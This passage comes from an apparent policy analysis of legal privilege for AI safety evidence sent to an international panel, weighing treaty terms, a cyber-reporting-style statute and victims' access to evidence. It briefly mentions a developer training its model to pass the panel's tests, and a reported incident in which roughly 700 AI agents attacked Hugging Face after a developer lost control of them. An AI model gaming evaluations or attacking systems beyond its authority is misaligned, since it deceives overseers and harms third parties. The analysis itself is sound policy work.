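where *w* is the file, *r* is a random number and *H* is a function that gives an unpredictable result if even one weight changes. The panel stores only *c*. In a dispute, the developer has to produce a file and a random number that give the same result. This proves that the file is the one the panel tested, but not that customers are using it, so someone would have to check the developer's servers too.

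Secure processors also have flaws. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. The weights are therefore at risk if the panel hosts the machine, and if the developer hosts it, the developer might learn the panel's questions and train its model to pass.

None of this technology stops a subpoena to the developer. It may even create more evidence, because the developer will normally have a record of the results.

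### Terms that would close the remaining gaps

A treaty could fix some of the weaknesses in how the OPCW and the IAEA protect companies. It could give the developer, not just its government, the right to classify its evidence, object to individual readers and refuse release to outsiders. It could also make the organization liable for leaks, or require governments to compensate the developer, as the American law on chemical inspections does.

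The immunity clauses would need to cover outside experts explicitly and define archives to include documents on loan. They should also state that a copy sent to a member government remains part of the organization's archives. Otherwise, a court might follow the usual reading of the Tin Council case and treat the copy as an ordinary government document. Whether courts may use leaked copies is also an open question in the United States, and a clause barring their use would settle it.

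A General Assembly resolution can't provide most of these protections, because it doesn't require national courts to create new privileges. The gaps that worry American developers most are in American law, so Congress would have to fill them. The statute would also need to bind state courts and state officials, because a rule for federal courts alone wouldn't apply to cases like California's suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

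Congress has already written a suitable model, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which protects reports about cyberattacks that companies send to the federal cybersecurity agency. Federal and state courts may not admit these reports, or documents that a company wrote solely to prepare them, as evidence or order their disclosure. Sending a report does not waive a legal privilege, and the public can't obtain the report under freedom-of-information law. Everything else stays open to discovery, including the company's ordinary logs.

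A similar act could name an international AI panel as a recipient. A developer could then write a candid account of an incident for the panel without creating new evidence against itself. The developer would still have to give a plaintiff the logs, earlier e-mails and test results the account was based on.

State law would need to provide matching protections. California's law on advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, exempts developers' incident reports to the state's emergency office from public-records requests, but it does not appear to keep them out of lawsuits.

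The act would need some exceptions. If a panel learned of an immediate danger to life, or of a flaw that attackers were already using, it should be able to warn the people at risk without waiting for the developer's consent. Developers might accept this more readily if the panel could warn people without naming the developer.

Better confidentiality terms would not give developers a reason to take part. Belfield's proposed agency would provide one, because countries outside its system could not import the most advanced chips. The existing panels can offer little beyond influence over their conclusions and perhaps a better reputation. In this respect, they are more like the FAO/WHO experts who ask food companies for evidence of contaminants than WHO's vaccine assessors.

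### The case against shielding safety evidence

California's complaint against OpenAI is an argument against new privileges. The state says that OpenAI gave it too little information even under subpoena, and its attorney general's office told the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". OpenAI describes its response as extensive and transparent. Only a court can compel both sides to produce their evidence, and a broad privilege would make that harder.

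Companies could also claim a privilege for documents that don't need it. Their lawyers might label every frank analysis of an accident as preparation for a report to the panel. The "sole purpose" test in the 2022 act should exclude from the privilege any analysis that the company also used to repair its systems, but a plaintiff who can't read the document will struggle to show that the company used it for anything else.

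Victims could lose more than they do under the similar law for hospitals, because an injured patient can show the medical record to another doctor. According to the California complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. Their raw logs may be almost useless to an outsider without the developer's tools and explanations. If the only clear account is the one written for the panel, leaving the logs open to discovery may not help a victim much.

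Supporters of a shield can point to aviation. A federal statute bars parties in damages suits from using the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, but the board's regulations let them use its purely factual reports. This keeps investigators' opinions on the cause out of court while leaving the facts available. However, the board can compel evidence and publishes its conclusions. A panel that relied on voluntary disclosure would see only what developers chose to send, and might have to keep part of it secret.

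The disagreement depends largely on what developers would share without legal protection. If they would send a panel nothing, then a privilege for documents written specially for the panel deprives plaintiffs of little, because those documents would not otherwise exist. If they would have written and shared the documents anyway, victims lose useful evidence and the public gains nothing. The OpenAI figures are limited evidence on this question. According to the state, the company told investigators about far more incidents than it told the public, although it had no immunity in either case. The investigators' legal powers probably explain more of that difference than any promise of secrecy could.

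A narrow privilege seems defensible on this evidence if it covers only the panel's files and documents written solely for the panel. A judge could be allowed to lift it when a victim can't prove a serious claim from the logs alone. Developers would dislike that exception because they could not be certain that a candid report would stay out of court. Without the exception, a company that had lost control of its agents could give an international panel the best explanation of what went wrong and withhold it from the people whose systems the agents had attacked.
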